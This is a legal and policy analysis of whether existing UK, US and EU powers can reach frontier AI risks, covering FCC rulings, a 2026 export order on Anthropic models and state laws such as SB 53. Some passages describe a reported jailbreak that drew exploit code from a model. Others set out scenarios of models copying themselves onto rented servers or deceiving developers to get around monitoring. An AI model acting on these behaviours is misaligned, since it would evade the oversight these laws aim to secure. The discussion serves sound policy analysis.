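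The second law, the Online Safety Act 2023, covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. It applies to some AI products, regardless of how powerful they are.

### Ofcom on chatbots and agents

Ofcom published its strategic approach to AI in June 2025. According to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 review by the law firm Bird & Bird, Ofcom holds that existing rules apply to services that use AI. If a company breaches its duties on security, resilience or online safety, Ofcom will follow its standard enforcement procedures whether or not AI was involved.

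Ofcom has also said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share output with others on the same service, and chatbots that search across many websites. Chatbots that can produce pornography need age checks. At the start of 2026, a chatbot that did none of these things and only talked to one user at a time was outside the Act, but in February the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

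Ofcom's enforcement so far fits this focus on content. In November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check users' ages. It later opened a formal investigation into the use of the Grok chatbot on the social network X.

The Act might help with one catastrophic risk, AI giving terrorists instructions for making weapons. Covered services must guard against terrorism, among other offences, so Ofcom could question a service that gave an attacker such instructions. But it would be asking about what the service showed its users, not whether the developer should have trained the model or could still shut it down.

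The Act is harder to apply to AI agents because it is about content, and agents also take actions. A social network has duties to its users if an agent posts scams there, but an agent that quietly rents servers and copies itself onto them may never post any content. Ofcom is studying agents through a joint forum with three other UK regulators. In October 2025, the forum asked businesses what practical and regulatory problems they faced in using agents.

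### A wiretap law becomes a security law

The UK's telecoms security duty is written into an Act of Parliament. In January 2025, the FCC tried to find a similar duty in a 1994 wiretap law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone and broadband companies to build networks that allow court-ordered surveillance.

The FCC was responding to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by China that had broken into at least eight US communications companies. The hackers reportedly reached systems that carriers use for wiretaps. They got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to a later FCC draft.

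Under Section 105 of the 1994 law, a carrier "shall ensure" that interception "within its switching premises" can start only with lawful authorisation. Lawmakers were mainly thinking about police officers and carriers' own staff. In its ruling of 15 January 2025, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, the FCC reasoned that if only authorised interception is allowed, carriers must prevent every other kind, including interception by foreign hackers.

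The FCC then listed what carriers would probably have to do to comply. They would need to change default passwords, limit employees' access by role, use multifactor authentication and fix known flaws. These measures would have to cover the whole company, since a hacker can break into an office computer and move through the network to the wiretap system.

This stretched the FCC's authority, even though the agency already regulated the carriers. It had used section 105 before to keep untrusted suppliers' equipment out of networks, but not to tell carriers how to manage their networks. It adopted the ruling five days before a new president took office, without consulting the public, and put it into effect immediately.

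Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, became chairman under President Trump. Three industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025 it withdrew the ruling. The FCC now called its own earlier reading unlawful, for three main reasons:

- Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling covered the carrier's entire business.
- Most appeals courts that have considered the question count only the capture of messages in transit as interception, while passwords and access controls also protect stored data.
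- The FCC can enforce rules it makes under the 1994 law, but it had made no rule here, and the law appears to leave direct enforcement to the courts.

The agency also thought the ruling was bad policy. It considered the duty too vague for carriers to know which flaws to fix first, and too rigid because it treated all carriers alike. It preferred to work with carriers, which had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats.

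Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the words "shall ensure" place a security duty on carriers and that the FCC has authority to implement it. She compared relying on voluntary promises to "governing by hope". If the ruling was unclear or rushed, she argued, the FCC could have consulted the public and improved it. She had proposed this, but her colleagues declined.

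The FCC's third legal objection was the easiest to fix, since the agency could have made a proper rule. The first was more serious. A judge might accept that a carrier has to secure any system from which a hacker could reach its wiretap equipment, but the phrase "within its switching premises" is hard to read as covering every computer in the company. A narrower rule might have survived, but no court ruled on either reading.

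In July 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the withdrawal was itself a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had described the withdrawal as a decision in a particular case, but GAO found that it set policy for all carriers covered by the law. GAO cannot strike down an agency's order, and it did not say which reading of section 105 was right.

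The dispute was about human hackers, but it also affects how well US networks can resist attackers who use AI. In May 2026, the UK authorities asked banks to speed up the same work, fixing known flaws, because of frontier models. The FCC still requires cybersecurity plans from some companies, such as applicants for undersea cable licences, but the withdrawal removed the general duty the agency had found in section 105.

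The withdrawal may also make it harder for the FCC to act later. Gomez worried that calling the power unlawful would "hamstring" the agency after the next hack, much as past denials of authority hurt the Food and Drug Administration in the tobacco case. A future FCC could still try to order carriers to fix flaws found by AI, but the carriers would quote the 2025 order in court.

### Stretching a power to remove AI rules

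An agency can also stretch its powers to weaken protections. While the FCC was preparing to drop its broad reading of the wiretap law, it began asking whether it could use the Communications Act to override state AI laws.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. The FCC took this up on 30 September in *Build America* (FCC, 2025), an inquiry into obstacles to building cable networks. According to Regulatory Oversight, the inquiry had a single sentence on AI, in which the FCC asked whether it should consider if state or local limits on AI were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services. In a companion proposal on wireless networks, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for overriding such laws, as quoted in HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). This suggests that the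 FCC did not yet have a strong theory of its own.

The FCC's main potential legal basis for preempting state AI laws is section 253 of the Act, which bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* quotes Carr as saying that states might regulate "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that the FCC might be able to help. PYMNTS reported that some companies and trade groups also urged the agency to read section 253 broadly.

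A narrow version of this argument is plausible. If a state banned phone companies from using AI to route calls, and one company could not run its network without AI, the FCC could reasonably say that the ban prevented that company from providing phone service. Section 253 would be much harder to use against California's Senate Bill 53, because requiring a frontier developer to report on catastrophic risks does not stop anyone from offering phone service.

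In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general, including California's, objected to the inquiry. They argued that the FCC has no authority over information services like AI and that its notice was too vague to support any action, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The state AI laws they cited included rules on rent-setting software, scams and automated decisions about consumers. They wrote that none of these was "remotely related" to limiting telecoms networks, as Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports.

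Gomez agreed, telling senators that month that the FCC's authority was "very dubious" because the Communications Act does not mention AI and there was no comprehensive federal framework for state laws to conflict with. Carr told the same hearing that he was "open-minded", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025).

A court could also reject a broad order under the major questions doctrine. Even if the order survived, its supporters might regret it. Public Knowledge argues that the FCC can override state law only where it has the power to regulate. If the FCC persuaded a court that it had authority over AI models, a later commission could cite that ruling to regulate the developers.

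By then President Trump had also directed the FCC's chairman, in an executive order of 11 December, to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could bring some disclosure to states that require none, but it could also replace stricter duties, such as California's.

The inquiry into cable networks has since led to a formal proposal, which the FCC adopted in June 2026. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) described rules on permit reviews and fees, which suggests that AI had become at most a side issue there. The last round of comments closed on 5 November. The wider fight over state AI laws continued. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move to override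 those laws since December 2025.

### Could the president cut off a runaway system?

Section 606 of the Communications Act contains a much stronger power over networks, but it belongs to the president, who can close or take control of communications facilities in a crisis. The conditions differ for radio and wires. The UK has a comparable power.

| Power | When the government can use it | What it can close or restrict |
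|---|---|---|
| Section 606(c), US | War, threat of war, disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations, and devices whose signals could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles |
| Section 606(d), US | War or threat of war | Facilities for communication by wire |
| Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, UK | A threat to public safety, public health or national security | A provider's right to run a network or service, through a direction to Ofcom |

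The Institute for Law & AI thought the word "device" in section 606(c) could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres that AI developers use, but that courts might well disagree and a president was unlikely to try using it that way. The section's history supports these doubts. Congress added the words about navigation in 1951, when officials feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities, a danger that has little to do with servers that happen to give off radio waves. President Truman used the power that year to prepare for silencing radio stations.

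Suppose a model has copied itself to servers in two American data centres, and the companies running them cannot or will not shut it down. The president could declare a national emergency and use section 606(c) to close nearby mobile phone masts, but data centres mostly connect to the internet by cable. Section 606(d) covers cables, but the president would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one. That might be believable if a foreign state had stolen the model and was using it to attack the power grid. It would be hard to defend after an accident at an American company, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests that judges will read an emergency law closely.

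The UK power has a more suitable trigger, since a runaway AI system could clearly threaten public safety. But it applies to the companies that provide networks, services and related facilities, so the government would be restricting a carrier to isolate one of its customers.

Any of these orders would also run into practical problems. The government would have to know where the copies were. Cutting a cable could disconnect hospitals or emergency services that share it. Copies in other countries would keep running. Even a successful order would only isolate the servers, and somebody would still have to go in and turn them off.

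## How export controls and defence production powers were stretched to AI developers

The president's emergency power over networks is one of many existing US powers that the government might try to use on a frontier model. The 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI ranked these powers by how much they could contribute to a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It considered five particularly promising:

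- the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry to serve national defence;
- export controls, which require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad;
- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that President Trump later used for his tariffs;
- conditions on federal grants and contracts;
- the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

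The Institute's short answer was still "no". Each power covers only some companies or activities. Export controls, for example, apply only when there is a foreign recipient. The Federal Trade Commission had made some companies delete models built from illegally collected data, but it had not traditionally dealt with weapons or national security. The Institute also thought that presidents should very rarely create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

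The survey deliberately included long shots and did not estimate how well each power would hold up in court. By then, President Biden had used the Defense Production Act on frontier developers. The Trump administration used export controls on one developer in 2026.

### A reporting duty from a Korean War law

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly uses this power to survey industries that matter for defence. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

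In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". They had to report their training runs and how they secured them, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order's definition of these models included ones that could evade human control through deception, so it covered part of the loss-of-control problem that most sector regulators never mention.

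Commerce said that by 29 January 2024 it had begun requiring reports. This was a fairly mild stretch of section 705, because the section is about gathering information and BIS had questioned AI companies before. But a normal survey describes an industry at one moment, while the order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal. They objected that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute's author found both arguments legally dubious, because Congress had repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense" and a duty to report does not stop anyone from training a model. The author still thought the peacetime use was unusually aggressive. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had said that using section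 705 this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

No court settled the argument. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026) and called its reporting requirement one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". Because the duty came from an executive order, a new president could end it unilaterally.

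Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order a developer to put other work first. The Institute thought this unlikely because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a related power to increase production of masks and ventilators, which is closer to what Congress had in mind.

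### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners to help them defend against cyberattacks.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

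At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

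The letter barred only "foreign persons" from using the models. The term broadly covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, which can include a visitor in Chicago or one of Anthropic's own engineers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Breaking the order could have led to criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for all users worldwide, including Americans.

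The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested this and found that several weaker models, including one from China, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the exploit code.

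Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Officials also had concerns independent of the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

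### How the order ended

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly eased the order on 26 June. More than 100 US companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His letter did not mention Fable 5, the version the public had been using.

Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

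Anthropic also made promises that had little to do with the jailbreak. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government testing. Lutnick had told the company on 26 June that its commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" was part of the progress so far. The order, which restricted two current models, had also become a way to bargain over future ones.

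### Did export law cover the models?

Commerce had sent is-informed letters about AI hardware before. In August 2022, for example, Commerce used one to require the chip maker Nvidia to get a licence before sending certain chips to China and Russia. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used them for sales to specific customers, but that the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

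Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

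**Is a model "technology"?** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit this definition best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

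The June letter applied to the models themselves. Mayer Brown thought this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say what other item the models were necessary for. He could have named software for carrying out cyberattacks, some of which the regulations already cover.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely available software. This defence looks weak because the exception applies to software that the public can get and freely pass on, and Anthropic sold access to Fable without publishing its weights. The exception matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal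 government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

**Is answering a prompt a "release"?** Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable user receives answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

BIS's past statements were a problem for Commerce. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it had also treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred.

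In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That is only modest evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, including a Canadian law firm and a Japanese student as well as a Chinese spy agency. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using this section to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

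Section 4817 might fill that gap, since it is about the technology rather than the country. But four members of Congress understood it to require interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked the department whether it had taken those steps.

### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's best argument is that a foreign user can gain a lot from a model without having its weights. A hostile intelligence service, for example, could get working attack code by asking the model for it. Rozenshtein writes that the definition of technology arguably covers such answers, because they may be necessary for using a controlled cyber tool. Anthropic clearly releases each answer to the user, so this argument avoids the dispute about whether access to a model is a release.

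Foreign developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. If enough answers let a rival build a similar model, Commerce could argue that selling access gradually gives away the technology.

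Commerce could defend the order's breadth on practical grounds. A Chinese agency could act through a customer in a third country, and Anthropic could not tell who its users were. If the safeguards had failed and officials had only days to respond, a temporary ban on all foreigners might have been the only effective option. Courts also tend to be cautious about second-guessing the government on national security.

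The argument based on Fable's answers best supports a narrow order. Most requests to Fable are unrelated to cyberattacks, and Lutnick did not name a dangerous type of answer or identify the controlled items involved. A ban on every answer makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, which was disputed.

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing it with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code. If BIS does not treat the possibility of recovering source code this way as a release, it is hard to see why it should treat distillation as one. Commerce could reply that distillation is easier and does more damage, but that is a reason to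 change the rule, which BIS can do openly.

The legal risk therefore depends on what exactly Commerce tries to restrict:

| What Commerce restricts | Who loses access | How strong the legal basis is |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Foreign recipients, including foreign staff who handle the weights | Fairly strong, since the weights are the item itself |
| Specific dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if Commerce names the controlled items they help with |
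| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak, because BIS had not treated remote use as an export |

Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order "plausible" three days after it was issued, before the text was public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, and a court would have had good reasons to reject the blanket ban based on the published arguments.

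The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not have solved the problem either. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it covers services more easily than export controls do. But the Act's exception for information might exempt a model's answers as well as its weights. The existing emergency order on information technology was also designed mainly for imports from foreign adversaries, not for American services sold abroad.

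### A lawsuit and two sets of questions

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government on 23 June and said losing the model had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow.

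Commerce withdrew the order a week later, removing the immediate reason for the lawsuit. No ruling on the order's legality has become public. Anthropic had the most at stake, but it complied and negotiated, and a company losing customers every day has good reason to prefer a quick deal to a legal precedent.

The four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains their twelve questions, including what tests Commerce had relied on, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce has not published a reply.

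In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed at a House hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but BIS does not have to consult them in the same way before telling a company that it needs a licence. One department could therefore impose the restriction by itself.

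After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. The evaluation remained private. Some Republicans also had doubts about the bureau's approach, and one asked whether Congress should look harder at its policies before funding more enforcement.

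### From voluntary testing to something like a licence

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. It required the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, has a leading role. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

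A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Wilson Sonsini noted that developers could do little to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the order sets no clear standard.

The executive order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the new arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

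The export order made it much riskier for developers to refuse to cooperate. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

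Critics call the result licensing because the government now influences when a developer releases a model and who gets it first. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export order implicitly threatens every other frontier developer. The criticism also comes from the right. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

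The comparison with licensing is only partly fair. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and OpenAI agreed to the delay. The arrangement also lacks the safeguards of a normal licensing system, which tells applicants what standard they have to meet, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it an "almost vibes-based system". The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but it was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

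The government's leverage is also limited because export controls restrict only foreign access. A developer that could reliably verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans during a similar order. Losing all foreign customers would still be expensive, and developers would have to keep their many foreign researchers away from the model.

Neither the framework nor the export order was designed for loss of control. The classified test measures hacking ability, so a model that deceives its operators but is mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold. The 30-day window opens when a developer is preparing to release a model. By then, the developer has finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for months. An export order like the one in June would not stop American staff from continuing to train the model or use it internally.

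## How agencies pass the risk to specialist bodies and legislatures

An agency with no power over a danger can still name another body to deal with it, much as the head of the US export control bureau pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the body that assesses models. This is often sensible, because few bank or health regulators employ people who can test an AI model. But it reduces the danger only if that other body has information about the model, staff who understand it and legal power over its developer.

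### Institutes that test models

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The government set it up in 2023 and made clear that it was not a regulator. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, to see whether the models could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also study whether models could escape human control. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and no statute entitles it to examine a model. It also cannot order a developer to delay, change or withdraw one.

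The institute works on dangers that sector regulators mostly do not address. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication, which covers getting money and computers, copying a model's weights, starting new copies and keeping them running. Models at the time could complete many of the separate steps but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

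If a newer model passed every test, the institute could tell the developer, suggest safeguards and warn ministers. The developer would then decide what to do, because no UK law clearly lets ministers stop a company from training or releasing a model on these grounds.

The institute gave such a warning in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. It wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

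Burnham responded mainly by asking AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. These measures could make the government better informed, but they give the institute no power over developers.

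In 2025 the Commerce Department told the US counterpart, CAISI, to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list left out loss of control. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) criticises the center's voluntary testing and puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

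By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This makes it harder for other agencies to rely on the centre. A bank supervisor who defers to its judgement can read its findings only if the centre shares them privately, and cannot easily tell whether politics influenced them.

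The US centre has one advantage over the UK institute. It shares a department with the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models in June, so an alarming test result could lead to an export order within days. But the centre would not make that decision itself, and the order would restrict only foreign access.

The White House's AI task force has also asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors might learn more than the centre does, but, like the centre, they could not order a developer to stop.

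### Thirteen regulators and a forum

In February 2024, UK ministers wrote to the main regulators asking for an update on their approach to AI. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 that replied, including the Bank of England, the FCA, Ofcom, the MHRA, the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. This was a much better response than the White House got when it asked US agencies to list their powers over AI.

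Ministers had asked each regulator about its skills, its plans for the next 12 months and the AI risks in the sectors and activities it regulated. A regulator could answer fully without mentioning a danger that no regulator was responsible for. The regulators mostly answered only what they were asked. Ofcom, for example, highlighted synthetic media, personalised content, and security and resilience.

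The government's 2023 white paper proposed a central function to monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps in regulation and help regulators coordinate. In February 2024 the government said it was recruiting a team for this and would consult on a register of AI risks. An election that July brought in a new government, and no public register appears to have followed. Even with a complete register, ministers or Parliament would still have had to give some body the power to fill the gaps it identified.

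The FCA, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office also work together in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published a paper on AI agents in March 2026. According to *DRCF*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the paper ranks systems on five levels of autonomy, from a "tool" that might summarise a document to an "autonomous actor". An "operator", on the middle level, might process expense claims, make payments and share personal data with other companies. The paper treats the two levels above that as largely theoretical.

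The forum separated familiar risks that agents make worse, such as cyberattacks and misuse of personal data, from new ones. One new risk is "action bundling", where an agent takes several legal and commercial steps at once and the customer cannot see what they have agreed to. Another is that agents might fix prices together without anyone telling them to. These new risks still fit the members' existing work, since the Competition and Markets Authority already deals with price-fixing.

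A forum like this is most useful when several regulators are responsible for the same problem. If a payment agent used personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, all four members might be involved, and they could agree on who should act first. The forum is much less useful when a danger falls outside every member's remit, because it has no powers of its own and its members can only combine the ones they already have. Ashurst lists the forum's next topics as new user interfaces, consumer robots and people's experiences of new technology, none of which is about a model escaping from its developer.

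### Three laws that name a receiver

California, New York and the EU have each passed a law that makes a public body responsible for some frontier AI risks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Models covered | Training used more than 10^26 operations | Training used more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
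| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Can it take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

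Both state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

**California.** Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
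- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California is unusual in naming loss of control in law, but its definition leaves out some important early warnings. If a model copied itself to rented servers and the developer shut the copies down a week later, before anyone was hurt, the incident would not count as a reportable loss of control. The developer might have to report it as deception, but only if the model had deceived the developer and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model had used a permission someone had forgotten to remove, the state might never learn of the incident.

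The Office of Emergency Services normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. It cannot order a developer to shut a model down. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaching its duties, for example by failing to report, but the law does not prohibit building a dangerous model.

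California officials may get more power later. Kornbluh describes an expert report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposes letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and requiring developers to prove that their shutdown controls work.

New York's RAISE Act places its AI office inside the state's financial regulator, which already supervises banks and insurers. The legislature gave the regulator a separate mandate for AI, so it does not have to rely on a broad reading of banking law. The office can make rules and must publish annual reports. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

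The arrangement is attractive because the department has experience examining complicated companies and already enforces cybersecurity rules. But under Biber's theory, the department's more visible work on banks and insurers could crowd out the AI office's work, so the office may need its own staff and budget.

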